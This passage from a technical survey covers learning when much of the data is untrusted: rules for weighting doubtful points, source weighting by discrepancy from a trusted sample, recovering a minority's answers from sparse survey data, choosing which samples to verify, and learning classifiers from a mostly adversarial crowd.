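Suppose the learner has 100 clean points and 1,000,000 untrusted ones that all have the same corruption rate. It can either keep only the clean points or keep everything.

| D | Corruption rate of the doubtful points | Clean points only | All points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0026 |
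| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 |

For D = 1, the untrusted data help when the rate is 0.05 and hurt when it is 0.2. For D = 100, they help at both rates, because 100 clean points are too few to estimate 100 coordinates well.

When the doubtful points are this numerous, the break-even rate is about √(D/k) for k clean points, so it falls as the trusted set grows. With 10,000 clean points and D = 1, the doubtful data must have a rate below 0.01 to be worth using. The number of doubtful points also matters. With 100 clean points and only 25 doubtful ones at a rate of 0.05, keeping the doubtful points would give 1/125 + 0.0025 = 0.0105, slightly worse than the 0.01 from discarding them.

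These figures leave out constants, which matter near the break-even rate. In the bounded case, fakes at a rate of 0.05 can shift the plain average by 0.1r, giving a squared error of 0.01r². That is no better than using the clean points alone, so the break-even rate for a plain average is closer to 0.05 than to 0.1.

For the Gaussian with d = 100, the formula puts the break-even rate at about 1, which can't be right. The proof covers only cases where the rule's value is below a small constant (1/432,450 in the paper), and even a value of 0.04 is far above that. The depth argument can instead be applied directly. At a rate of 0.2, the true mean has a depth of at least 40 per cent of the data. A location 0.67 standard deviations away has a depth of at most 40 per cent, even if every corrupted point lies beyond it. Apart from sampling error, the Tukey median is therefore within 0.67 of the mean,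 for a squared error of at most 0.45, compared with 1 for the clean points alone. By the same calculation, the untrusted data stop helping at a rate of about 0.25, and above 1/3 the argument gives no guarantee.

### Partial weights

Instead of either keeping or discarding a doubtful point, the learner could give it a smaller weight. Chaudhuri and colleagues find that, in the bounded case, the best weight for a point falls linearly as its corruption rate rises and reaches zero at a cut-off.

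The gain over the simple rule is small. Let A be the value for the clean points alone and B the value for the doubtful points alone. The best mixture has a value of AB/(A + B), which is always at least half the smaller of A and B. In the table's second row, A is 0.01 and B is 0.04, so the best mixture gives the doubtful points a total weight of 20 per cent and lowers the value from 0.01 to 0.008.

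In the paper's simulations, which used 10,000 points and both bounded and one-dimensional Gaussian data, the threshold rule and the weights both did better than the ordinary mean or median of all the data. The weights did slightly better than the threshold rule on bounded data, but had no clear advantage on Gaussian data.

### Why a cleverer method can't use the discarded points

The adversary can make the discarded points useless to any method. Suppose each genuine draw is r or −r, and the probability of r is either 45 or 55 per cent. The mean is then −0.1r or 0.1r, and the learner has to find out which.

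At a corruption rate of 0.2, the adversary can make the doubtful points look like flips of a fair coin in both cases. If the true share of r is 45 per cent, it sets 70 per cent of its fakes to r, so the overall share is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.5. If the true share is 55 per cent, it sets 30 per cent of them to r, and the overall share is again 0.5. The doubtful points then contain no information about which case is real, however many there are. The learner can use only its 100 clean points, and a majority vote among them is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. When the learner picks the wrong case, its squared error is at least of order 0.01r², which matches the rule's value for the clean points.

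This attack works at a corruption rate of about 9 per cent. It fails at 5 per cent, because the adversary can raise a share of 45 per cent only to 47.75 per cent and lower a share of 55 per cent only to 52.25 per cent, and a million points are easily enough to tell those two shares apart.

The general proof uses shares of 1/2 − δ and 1/2 + δ, where δ is now a small shift in probability. The adversary can hide the difference on every point whose corruption rate is above roughly 2δ. Telling the coins apart requires about 1/δ² other points, so Chaudhuri and colleagues choose δ so that slightly too few remain. The resulting lower bound matches the threshold rule up to a constant for every pattern of corruption rates. A similar argument works for Gaussians in one dimension.

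### The gap in high dimension

For Gaussians in d dimensions, the rule and the lower bound no longer match. A strong lower bound requires many possible means, and the adversary needs a higher corruption rate to hide them all at once. The construction shifts √d of the mean's coordinates up or down by δ, which gives 2^√d possible means. Hiding all of them requires a corruption rate of about δ√d. At that rate, the learner's squared error is at least of order √d·δ², but the rule's value is of order d·δ².

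The best possible squared error therefore lies between the rule's value and that value divided by √d. For d = 10,000, these differ by a factor of 100, or 10 in the error. The same gap remains for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the gap "non-trivial" and leave open whether it comes from the problem or from their proofs.

They point out that neither bound can be right for every pattern of rates. A refined version of their lower bound confirms that the rule's value is of the right order if all the points have the same rate, but in semi-verified learning that value can be far too high. Suppose the learner has four verified points in 10,000 dimensions and 90 per cent of the other data is fake. The Tukey median fails at that rate, so the rule uses only the verified points and gives a squared error of d/k = 2,500. Yet four verified points were enough to choose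 from a list of 20 candidates with a squared error of at most 100, in any dimension. The rule's value is too high here because it uses the doubtful points only when they can produce a single answer, but they can still help by narrowing the choice to a list.

Chen and colleagues' high-accuracy lists indicate how much accuracy can be lost by discarding the untrusted data. With enough untrusted data, their squared error is about log(1/α)/√k, compared with d/k from averaging the k verified points. If k is a fixed multiple of d, averaging has the larger error by a factor proportional to √d. But the lists are impractical to compute, so a learner with enough verified points for a good average should still discard data this corrupt.

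### Weighting sources by comparison with a reference sample

The threshold rule requires corruption rates, which are often unknown. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019) instead measures the quality of each source by comparing it with a small trusted sample. The goal is to use data from N sources to learn a predictor that works well on the target distribution. Source i supplies m_i labelled examples from its own distribution.

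They compare a source with the trusted sample by its discrepancy,

disc_i = max over h of |err_i(h) − err_T(h)|,

where h ranges over the predictors the learner is willing to consider, err_i is the average loss on source i and err_T is the average loss on the trusted sample. If a source has all its labels flipped, a classifier that is wrong on 10 per cent of the trusted sample is wrong on about 90 per cent of the source, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. A source can differ from the trusted sample in other ways and still have a low discrepancy, provided that the differences don't affect how well any of the predictors perform. Total variation distance would count all such differences.

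For yes-or-no labels, the learner can estimate the discrepancy by training one classifier. The learner flips the source's labels, combines the source with the trusted sample, and looks for a classifier that does well on both. If the source is sound, its flipped labels contradict the trusted ones, so no classifier can do well on both. Finding one that does therefore shows that the source and the trusted sample disagree.

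The learner then chooses non-negative weights w_i that sum to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i disc_i + c·√(Σ w_i²/m_i),

and trains on the weighted data. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted sample, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. The constant c sets the balance between them. When c is very large, the learner trains on all the data equally. When c is close to 0, all the weight goes to the source with the lowest discrepancy, which is the trusted sample itself if the learner includes it as a source. Konstantinov and Lampert choose c by cross-validation on the trusted sample.

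This resembles the threshold rule, with discrepancy in place of the corruption rate. Solving for the weights shows that each example's weight again falls linearly as its source's discrepancy rises, reaching zero at a cut-off. If the trusted sample has k examples, the learner uses no other source unless at least one has a discrepancy below c/√k, which has the same form as the break-even corruption rate of √(D/k).

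### The error bound

The objective comes from a bound on the predictor's error. With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected loss on the target distribution exceeds that of the best available predictor by at most

4 Σ w_i R_i + 2 Σ w_i disc_i + 6M·√(ln(4/δ)/2)·√(Σ w_i²/m_i).

Here disc_i is the true discrepancy between the two distributions, M is the largest possible loss, and R_i measures how easily the predictors can fit random noise on source i. The discrepancy term has a factor of 2 because the proof moves from the target distribution to the weighted sources and back, and each move adds at most Σ w_i disc_i to the bound. Konstantinov and Lampert leave R_i out of the objective because they expect it to be similar for all sources.

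The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing weights than as a guarantee. For a classifier trained on 100 trusted examples with δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.89. The bound also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance, while the algorithm chooses them using the data, and it contains the true discrepancies, which the learner has to estimate. If the trusted sample is small, some predictor will do unusually well or badly on it by chance, so even a perfect source will appear to have a substantial discrepancy. This affects all the outside sources similarly, so it may not change their ranking, but the method still needs a larger trusted sample when the predictors are more flexible. Konstantinov and Lampert leave open how the gains depend on the size of the trusted sample.

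### The experiments

Konstantinov and Lampert trained linear classifiers to tell whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative. For each of 957 products in turn, they used 100 of its reviews as the trusted sample and 100 reviews of every other product as an untrusted source. Their method had an average error of 28.9 per cent, compared with 30.1 per cent for training on the trusted sample alone and 31.2 per cent for training on everything. A simpler approach, which rescaled each product's data before merging, had an error of 29.8 per cent. Their method thus reduced the error by 1.2 percentage points using 95,600 additional reviews, whereas using all the reviews equally increased it.

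The second experiment used photographs of animals, with 85 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the animal is black. The images were divided into a trusted sample and 59 sources of 500 images each. Some of the sources were then corrupted in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the images. This gave 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. The table shows in how many of them the method was clearly better than each alternative, meaning that its average error was lower by more than the sum of the two standard deviations.

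| Corrupted sources (of 59) | Better than the trusted sample alone | Better than all the data merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 |
| 55 | 325 | 479 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 |

In the remaining combinations, the method and the alternative were about equal. With 50 corrupted sources, only about 15 per cent of the untrusted data was sound, but the method still made good use of it. Methods that trained a model on each source and took a median did much worse once most of the sources were corrupt. When every source was corrupt, the method performed about as well as the trusted sample alone, which is the best anyone could expect. None of these corruptions was tailored to the method, so the results don't show how well it would perform against an adversary that knew how it worked.

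### Later work on multiple sources

If more than half of the sources are sound, the learner doesn't need a trusted sample. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) keep a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is small. Any source that passes must be close to at least one sound source, so it can do little harm. Their adversary is stronger than the one in the 2019 paper because it can rewrite individual examples after seeing all the data.

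Let α now be the share of sources that are sound, and let each have m examples. The excess error is then of order

1/√(αNm) + (1 − α)/√m,

ignoring logarithms. With 100 sources of 1,000 examples each and α = 0.9, this is about 0.0065, compared with 0.032 for a learner that uses one sound source alone. Pooling data can therefore benefit an honest participant even when a tenth of the others are malicious.

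The learner must keep track of which source each example came from. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that if it merges the sources before learning, an adversary can cause an error above (1 − α)/(8α) with probability above 1 in 20, however much data there is. For α = 0.8, that is an error of about 3 per cent on a problem that some classifier could solve without error. They also prove that if a fixed share of the sources is corrupt, adding more sources is not enough to bring the error to zero, and each source has to supply more examples as well.

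Their algorithm was mainly of theoretical interest, because it discards a source only when tampering is certain, which takes impractically large datasets to establish. *FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) replaces the fixed cut-off with a relative one that keeps the sources most similar to the others. It also compares how fairly classifiers treat different groups on each source, because corrupted data can make a classifier unfair without making it much less accurate. The method still requires most sources to be sound.

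Some methods apply discrepancy-based weighting to single examples instead of whole sources. *BEACON* (2026) does this to train robot policies on data from multiple domains, learning the weights and the policy together. A learner can then keep the useful part of a mixed source, but it has to determine many more weights from the same data.

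## How small can the reliable fraction be?

Methods that weigh whole sources need many examples from each one. In a survey, a contributor may answer only four or five questions, which is too few to judge their reliability. Meister and Valiant prove in *A Data Prism* that a learner can still use such answers when only a small fraction α of the contributors is reliable. How small α can be depends on how many questions each contributor answers, and there is a sharp threshold below which the whole dataset can be worthless.

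Their model has d items, each of which is true or false. Each of the n contributors reports on r random items. A reliable contributor gets each answer wrong independently with probability p < 1/2. The other contributors can give any answers and may work together. The semi-verified learner also knows the true values of k random items, which are its verified examples. (In Zeng and Shen's crowdsourcing method, the learner picks these items.) The learner must assign a value to every item and, with probability at least 1 − δ, get at most a fraction ε of them wrong.

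### The threshold

Recovery is possible when

r > log_{2−2p}(1/α), or equivalently α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

The number of verified values this takes depends on α, p, ε and δ, but not on d.

The threshold comes from comparing how common different answer patterns are on a set of r items. There are 2^r possible patterns, so the average pattern has a share of 2^(−r) of the reports on that set. A reliable contributor gets all r answers right with probability (1 − p)^r, so the correct pattern has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r. If this is more than 2^(−r), the correct pattern is more common than average, and some other pattern must be less common than average. The learner can therefore rule out every pattern with a share of 2^(−r) or less without ruling out the correct one. For r = 5, this may rule out only one of the 32 patterns, but the learner can do it for every set of five items.

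If α(1 − p)^r is at most 2^(−r), the adversary can make all the patterns equally common. Reliable contributors produce any given pattern with j wrong answers with probability p^j(1 − p)^(r−j). This is largest when j = 0, so they never push a pattern's share above 2^(−r). The adversary tops up each pattern by

2^(−r) − α·p^j(1 − p)^(r−j),

which is never negative and adds up to 1 − α over all the patterns, exactly the adversary's share of the data. The reports then look like coin flips whatever the true values are, and collecting more of them doesn't help. The learner knows the k verified values and can only guess the rest.

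Suppose α = 1/16 and p = 0. Then r = 4 is exactly at the threshold. The correct pattern gets 1/16 of the reports, and the adversary can give 1/16 to each of the other fifteen. If α were 0.07, the adversary would have 0.93 to divide among those fifteen patterns, an average of 0.062 each, so at least one would fall below 1/16. If α stayed at 1/16 but contributors answered five questions, the correct pattern would still get 1/16 of the reports, while the average across all patterns would fall to 1/32.

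With p = 0.1, the threshold is log(16)/log(1.8), or about 4.7, so r = 5 is enough. The correct pattern then has a share of at least 0.037, compared with an average of 0.031. The table shows the value α must exceed in other cases.

| Answers per contributor (r) | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

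Estimating a mean involved no such threshold, because every real data point showed all d coordinates. Here each contributor shows only r of them.

Recommendation systems often handle sparse ratings by assuming that a few types of user explain all the ratings. But if everyone gives only r answers, r types are enough to fit any set of answers exactly. Meister and Valiant therefore think it very unlikely that this approach could pick out a group smaller than 1/r of the contributors. For r = 10, this limit is 10 per cent, while their own threshold without errors is about 0.1 per cent.

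### Recovering the values when r = 2

The algorithm rules out patterns without using verified values, which it needs only in the next stage. Suppose r = 2, p = 0 and α = 0.26. For two items x and y, 30 per cent of the reports are true–true, 14 per cent true–false, 27 per cent false–true and 29 per cent false–false. The algorithm rules out true–false because its share is below 25 per cent, so if x is true, y must be true.

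Whichever pattern the learner rules out, one of the two values of x determines y. The same holds when x is paired with any other item, so one value of x must determine at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic value of x, and the opposite value the pessimistic one. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. It guesses that every item has its pessimistic value.
2. It compares these guesses with the verified values of some random items.
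3. If they all agree, it accepts the guesses. If more than 5 per cent of the guesses were wrong, 90 checks would miss this less than 1 per cent of the time.
4. If a check fails, the item in question must have its optimistic value. The algorithm accepts the values that this determines for at least half of the other items.

Either way, each round settles at least half of the remaining items. The algorithm stops when at most an ε/2 fraction of the items is left, and fills in their values arbitrarily. For ε = 0.05, this takes at most six rounds.

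### Larger sets

For larger r, the algorithm works down from sets of r items to single items. For any set of r − 1 items and any other item v, at least one pattern on the set determines v, because otherwise all 2^r patterns on the r items would still be possible. The set has only 2^(r−1) patterns, so one of them must determine at least a fraction 1/2^(r−1) of the items outside the set. The algorithm treats this pattern as the optimistic one and assumes it is false. Every set of r − 1 items now has a ruled-out pattern, so the algorithm can repeat the step with smaller sets until it has a guess for each item.

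These additional exclusions are only assumptions, so a failed check takes more work to resolve. Suppose r = 3 and the guess for x is wrong. The true value of x determines at least half of the other items, but only through the exclusions for pairs, which may be false. The algorithm therefore checks these derived values against more verified examples and accepts them if they agree. If the value for y is wrong, then x and y together have the pattern that the algorithm ruled out for that pair. It ruled out that pattern because the pattern would determine at least a quarter of the other items through the exclusions for triples. Those exclusions come directly from the data, so the algorithm can rely on them.

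With r = 5, reaching exclusions that come from the data may take four failed checks. A round might then settle only a sixteenth of the remaining items, so reaching ε = 0.05 could take almost 60 rounds.

### The number of verified values

The algorithm needs on the order of 4^r·log(1/δ)/ε verified values, ignoring smaller factors. The value of r is the smallest whole number above the threshold, because a learner with more answers per contributor can use them in smaller groups. With p = 0, this number of verified values grows roughly as 1/α². For r = 5, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 94,000, so the method is worthwhile only if there are many more items than that.

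A slower method needs far fewer verified values. Meister and Valiant use a theorem of Haussler to show that a list of at most e(r + 1)(2e/γ)^r assignments of values to the d items (where e is about 2.718) is enough to approximate every assignment that avoids all the ruled-out patterns. Each of those assignments differs from some candidate on the list on at most a fraction γ of the items. For r = 5 and γ = 0.025, the list needs at most about 8 trillion candidates, however many items there are. The learner picks the candidate that agrees with the most verified values. This takes on the order of (r·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε verified values, or about 390 in the same example, ignoring constants. But the running time appears to be at least d^r, whereas the algorithm that works in rounds takes time proportional to d if it can look up the reports on any set immediately.

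Neither method can guarantee that every value is correct. If "all false" is the only pattern the learner can rule out for each set of r items, up to r − 1 items could be false, and they could be anywhere. The learner would have to check almost every item to find them.

### The number of contributors

The learner needs enough reports on every set of r items to estimate how common each pattern is, so the number of contributors has to grow as d^r. With 1,000 items and r = 5, there are about 8 trillion sets. Even r = 2 takes about 1.8 billion contributors when α = 0.3, p = 0 and δ = 0.01. The correct pattern then has an expected share of 30 per cent, and its share must not fall to 25 per cent by chance for any of about 500,000 pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3,500 reports per pair.

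The number falls to roughly a multiple of d if the learner can assign the sets and the unreliable answers on one set don't depend on which other sets the learner asks about. The algorithm can then find optimistic patterns by sampling a few sets. The second condition matters because an adversary who knew the sample could make it unrepresentative.

The multiple of d also depends on when the learner collects the reports. If it already has the verified values, the multiple is polynomial in 1/α, 1/ε and log(1/δ). If it collects the reports first, it has to prepare for every possible outcome of the k checks, and the multiple grows exponentially with k.

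*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) gives a method that needs only about as many raters as items, but many more ratings from each rater. The method aims to select a fraction β of the items whose average quality is within ε of the best possible. Each rater must provide on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings, ignoring logarithmic factors. For α = 1/16 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 41 million.

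Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method could work with few answers per contributor and close to d contributors. For r = 2, following chains of implications reduces the number of pairs required from about d² to d^1.5. They doubt that an efficient algorithm could use fewer than about d^(r/2) sets, or about 32 million for 1,000 items and r = 5.

Later work reaches that number for a related problem, in which the learner looks for hidden values that satisfy many small constraints. *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (Guruswami, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs about d^(r/2) constraints to find values satisfying nearly all of them, even if an adversary chooses which items each constraint covers. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the $n^{k/2}$ Threshold* (Basu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives one that needs fewer constraints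 but more running time, and it also requires the sets of items to be random. In both papers, the patterns that a constraint excludes depend partly on chance. The adversary can influence those patterns in the survey problem, so these results don't settle the question.

Linear regression has a similar limit when each contributor supplies a batch of examples. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, give an algorithm that works with batches of as few as about log²(1/α) examples, although smaller batches take more computing time. They also give evidence that batches much smaller than log(1/α) would require exponential time. If half of all single examples were reliable, a random group of r would be entirely reliable with probability 2^(−r). An algorithm that could handle such a low fraction of reliable batches would therefore also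 solve the problem for single examples, which researchers believe is hard. This limit concerns computing time, unlike Meister and Valiant's threshold, below which the data don't contain enough information.

### Learning about a minority in a mixed population

Meister and Valiant mainly use the method to learn the preferences of one group within a larger population. Suppose a company has a large survey in which each customer rated a few products, and it wants to know what full-time students like, but the survey didn't ask who was a student. The company hires some students to rate a small random selection of the products, then uses their answers to extract students' preferences on all the products from the survey. "Reliable" here means "student", and the other customers aren't dishonest but can have any tastes at all. An earlier version of *A Data Prism* gives a medical example, in which researchers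 have a large database of health records and want to know which conditions are common among people with a certain genetic mutation. The records don't show who has the mutation, but the researchers can study a few people who do.

Other customers have no reason to change their answers according to which products the company asks about, so the version that needs only about d contributors may apply. But the company would have to design the survey for it. An old survey with randomly chosen products would need about d^r customers.

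The method also assumes that students share one answer for each product, and that each student departs from it independently with probability p. If students are split 55 to 45 on some products, p is 0.45, and with α = 1/16 each customer would need to rate 30 products. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) provides ways to test the assumption. One measure is the average share of a group's members who choose its most popular answer, which corresponds to 1 − p. Another compares agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders. The paper cites disagreement as high as 40 per cent between people rating the outputs of language models. If two students disagreed that often, p would be about 0.28, and each customer would need to rate eight products.

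Some errors come from individual annotators contradicting themselves. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, people gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. This inconsistency alone would put p at about 0.15 and r at six.

Errors may not be independent either. If arts students and science students have different tastes, a student who disagrees with the common answer on one product is more likely to do so on another. The company could study arts students separately, but this lowers α. Halving α requires one more rating per customer when p = 0, and the company would have to hire only arts students.

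Students must also be as likely as other customers to have rated any given set of products. If few students rated garden furniture, α could fall below the threshold for sets that include it, even if they make up a large share of the survey.

Finally, the verified values have to be the group's true answers, and one hired student's opinion may differ from the group's. A single wrong value can make the algorithm accept false values for half of the products. With p = 0.1, the majority view of eleven students is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, so the company should hire several students to rate each product it checks.

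## Does it help to choose which examples to verify?

In most of the methods so far, the verified examples are a random sample. But a learner could often look through the untrusted data first and then choose which points to have checked. Black and Ye call each such check a verification query, which tells the learner whether one chosen point came from p*.

A query can be less informative than a verified example. If a dataset has ten equal clusters and only one is real, a single verified example identifies it, but a learner that uses queries may have to check points from nine clusters. A query about a random point finds a real one with probability α, so collecting k verified examples this way takes about k/α queries. Choosing helps only if the learner can tell beforehand which points are worth checking.

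Queries also require a checker who can trace where a point came from, since a real point and a fake one may have the same value. For example, a company can't tell from one rating whether a customer is a student, but it can ask the customer.

### Testing whether a distribution is uniform

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether people view its million products equally often. Half of its page views come from bots, but the shop can investigate any view to learn whether a person made it. The general task is to decide whether p* is uniform over N outcomes or at least ε away from uniform in total variation distance, when only a fraction α of the samples come from p*.

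Black and Ye show that when the trusted set is given in advance, the learner must rely on it almost entirely. A numerical example of their construction has two cases. In one, people and bots both view all the products equally often. In the other, people view half of the products three times as often as the rest, which puts p* at a distance of 0.25 from uniform, and the bots do the reverse. The combined views are spread evenly in both cases, so the shop can't use them to tell the cases apart, however many it collects.

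The shop must therefore rely on the verified views. It doesn't know which products are popular, so the only sign of uneven viewing is that two verified views fall on the same product slightly more often. Among 1,000 verified views, the expected number of matching pairs is 0.5 in the even case and 0.6 in the uneven one, which is too few to tell the cases apart. Among 16,000, the expected numbers are 128 and 160, and a cut-off halfway between them identifies the right case about nine times in ten. In general, the tester needs on the order of √N/ε² verified points, which is 16,000 for N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.25.

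### Checking only the samples that match

To solve this, Black and Ye look for matches, or collisions, in the untrusted data and use nearly all the queries to check them. In both cases, 30,000 page views contain about 450 pairs on the same product. People made both views in 25 per cent of these pairs if their viewing is even, and in 31 per cent if it is uneven, because the products that people prefer produce many pairs made entirely by people. Checking both views in 400 of the pairs takes 800 queries and again gives the right verdict about nine times in ten. Checking views at random would not distinguish the two cases, because people make half the views in both.

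The bots in this example spread their views widely. If they instead concentrated on 30,000 of the products, they would create thousands more pairs, and only about 3 per cent of all pairs would come from people alone. Most queries would then be wasted. With only 30,000 views, the shop couldn't tell which products the bots had chosen, since there would be only about one bot view for every two of those products.

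More untrusted data solves this problem. With a million views, the bots' products get about 17 bot views each and stand out. The tester can then split each popular product into several artificial ones and assign its views among them at random. This breaks up most of the bots' pairs without changing the distance between any two distributions. After the split, n samples contain at most about n collisions, and a uniform p* accounts for a share of roughly α²n/N of them. The tester has to notice a relative change of about ε² in that share, which takes on the order of

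N/(nα²ε⁴)

queries, for any n between √N/(αε²) and N. The tester must also check some samples at random to estimate how many are real, because a larger number of real samples would produce more collisions too.

Drawing ten times as many samples therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of ten. The table gives the figures for N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.25 and α = 1/2, ignoring constants. The last row also ignores logarithms.

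| Untrusted samples | Verification queries |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 32,000,000 | 32 |

In the first row, the tester checks every sample and finds about 16,000 real ones, the same number it would need in a trusted set. With a million samples, about 1,000 queries replace those 16,000 verified points. Black and Ye prove that when n is much smaller than N, no way of choosing the queries can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

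The last row comes from a different method. With 32 views of every product, the shop can pick a few products at random and check some of the views of each. If viewing is even, people make half of each product's views. In the uneven case, they make either three quarters or one quarter of each product's views, and a few dozen checks are enough to tell the two cases apart.

The same approach can test whether two unknown distributions are the same when both sources are contaminated. The number of queries is then inversely proportional to the square of the number of samples, falling from about 127,000 queries at 127,000 samples to about 2,000 at a million. When testing whether a distribution is uniform, the method also works against an adversary that sees the real samples before choosing its fakes, though it is less efficient by a factor of log N.

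### Where choosing gains nothing

Choosing which flips to check doesn't help a learner estimate the bias of a coin. Black and Ye prove that this takes on the order of 1/(αε²) checks, where α is the fraction of flips that are real and ε is the desired accuracy, even with unlimited untrusted flips. For α = 1/2 and an accuracy of one percentage point, that is about 20,000 checks. Checking flips at random takes about as many, since the estimate requires 10,000 real flips and about half of the flips checked are real.

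The proof again uses two cases that the learner can't tell apart without checking flips. Either the real and the fake coin are both fair, or the real one lands heads 51 per cent of the time and the fake one 49 per cent. In both cases, half of all flips are heads. If the learner checks a flip that shows heads, it is real with probability 50 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second, so each query is no more informative than one flip of the real coin. Collisions don't help either, because they are so common when there are only two outcomes.

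The coin is a hard case partly because a flip has no other features to guide the choice. *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) studies how to estimate an average, such as the share of patients with a disease, when the analyst knows other facts about each patient and pays for each diagnosis. The algorithm divides the patients into groups whose members mostly have the same diagnosis, then requests more diagnoses from the groups that appear most mixed. With k diagnoses, the squared error is roughly ν/k, where ν is the error rate of the best classifier, plus a term that shrinks almost exponentially as k grows. Random sampling gives 0.25/k for a disease that half the patients have. If the other facts predict the diagnosis correctly 95 per cent of the time, the analyst needs about a fifth as many diagnoses as with random sampling, ignoring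 constants and logarithms.

Morimoto and colleagues assume that every record belongs to the population of interest. The same idea could guide verification if page views included details that distinguished bots from people, such as the time between clicks. A bot operator who could imitate those details would remove the advantage.

### Classifiers from a mostly adversarial crowd

Zeng and Shen's method for mostly adversarial crowds also depends on choosing what to verify. It uses trusted answers on items that workers disagree about to dismiss unreliable workers. These answers give the correct label, whereas a verification query shows only whether a point is reliable.

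*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach for crowds in which a fraction α of the workers never make mistakes. Its method needs at most 2/α trusted answers, and one is enough when α = 0.4. Zeng and Shen allow the reliable workers to err with a small probability η and replace most of the labels with comparisons, which can be easier to make. For example, a medical resident may be unable to judge whether a patient needs intensive care but can often say which of two patients is sicker.

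The classifier gives each item a score and labels it positive if the score is above a threshold. The algorithm learns it as follows:

1. It sorts a sample of items by asking groups of workers which item in a pair is more likely to be positive. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, determines which pairs to ask about.
2. It finds the point in the sorted list where the labels change from negative to positive. Binary search needs the labels of only about ten items in a list of 1,000.
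3. It trains a first classifier on these items.
4. It looks for the first classifier's mistakes in a much larger sample. To do so, it sorts and labels a small part of the sample and keeps the two items on either side of the change. Any item that ranks below the lower one is negative, and any that ranks above the upper one is positive. Items in between go through steps 1 and 2.
5. It trains a second classifier on a sample in which the first is wrong half the time.
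6. It trains a third on items where the first two disagree, and outputs the majority vote of the three.

For a final error of 1 per cent, each classifier can have an error of up to 5 per cent on the items it was trained for. This saves a lot of work, because only the smaller training samples need labels that are almost certainly correct. The large sample in step 4 needs only a few votes per item on average.

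In steps 1 and 2, the algorithm accepts a vote only if the majority is large enough. Otherwise it uses a trusted answer to prune the crowd and starts again from step 1. Step 4 uses too few votes per item for this check. So before step 4, the algorithm has larger groups of workers compare a separate test sample with the two reference items, and it consults the trusted labeller if any vote is too close.

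### What the algorithm costs

The table shows how the number of questions grows, ignoring logarithmic factors except where the logarithm is the main term. Here d is the number of inputs to a linear classifier, and the shares of reliable workers are fixed.

| Type of question | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the crowd | d/ε | log(d/ε) |
| Comparisons from the crowd | 0 | d/ε |
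| Trusted answers | constant | constant |

Comparisons replace labels but don't reduce the total number of questions. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons and saves about 990 labels, so it saves money only if a comparison costs less than about 9 per cent as much as a label. The whole algorithm breaks even at a higher comparison price because it sorts only the smaller samples. But Zeng and Shen note that crowdsourcing platforms often pay the same for every answer, in which case the only benefit is that comparisons are easier to get right.

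The number of trusted answers needed depends on how many workers each one removes. In the earlier example, where 20 per cent of the workers were reliable and erred at most 1 per cent of the time, each answer removed nearly a fifth of the crowd, but this assumed the learner knew exactly how everyone would vote. In practice the learner has to estimate the votes from a sample of workers, so it accepts only majorities of at least 95 per cent, and each trusted answer is guaranteed to remove only about 2.5 per cent of the crowd. Under the algorithm's update rule, raising the reliable share from 20 to 70 per cent then takes up to 40 trusted labels, or up to 40 trusted comparisons if the same figures hold for comparisons.

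Choosing the trusted set at random would be much less efficient. If the adversarial workers lie about only 1 per cent of the items, a random set of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of those items, and finding 40 of them would take about 4,000 trusted answers. The learner needs far fewer because it uses the workers' disagreements to choose which items to verify.

Pruning has its own drawback when the crowd is large and each worker answers only a few questions. The learner can't remove workers who haven't answered anything yet, so each new worker has to answer the earlier test questions correctly before joining. A reliable worker who errs 1 per cent of the time would answer all of 40 such questions correctly only about two times in three.

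The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The error rate η of the reliable workers must be below a sixteenth of their share of the crowd, both for labels and for comparisons. With a share of 20 per cent, that means below 1.25 per cent. Otherwise pruning could remove reliable workers too fast.
- This limit applies to every item, so no question can be hard for the reliable workers. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 per cent of people wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The algorithm can cope with such a question only if the reliable workers nearly always know the answer.
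- Some classifier of the chosen kind must be correct on every item, and an efficient algorithm must exist for learning it from clean labels. Without a perfect classifier, the sorted list might not have a single point where the labels change.
- The trusted labeller must always be right, about comparisons as well as labels.

### High-dimensional means and general classifiers

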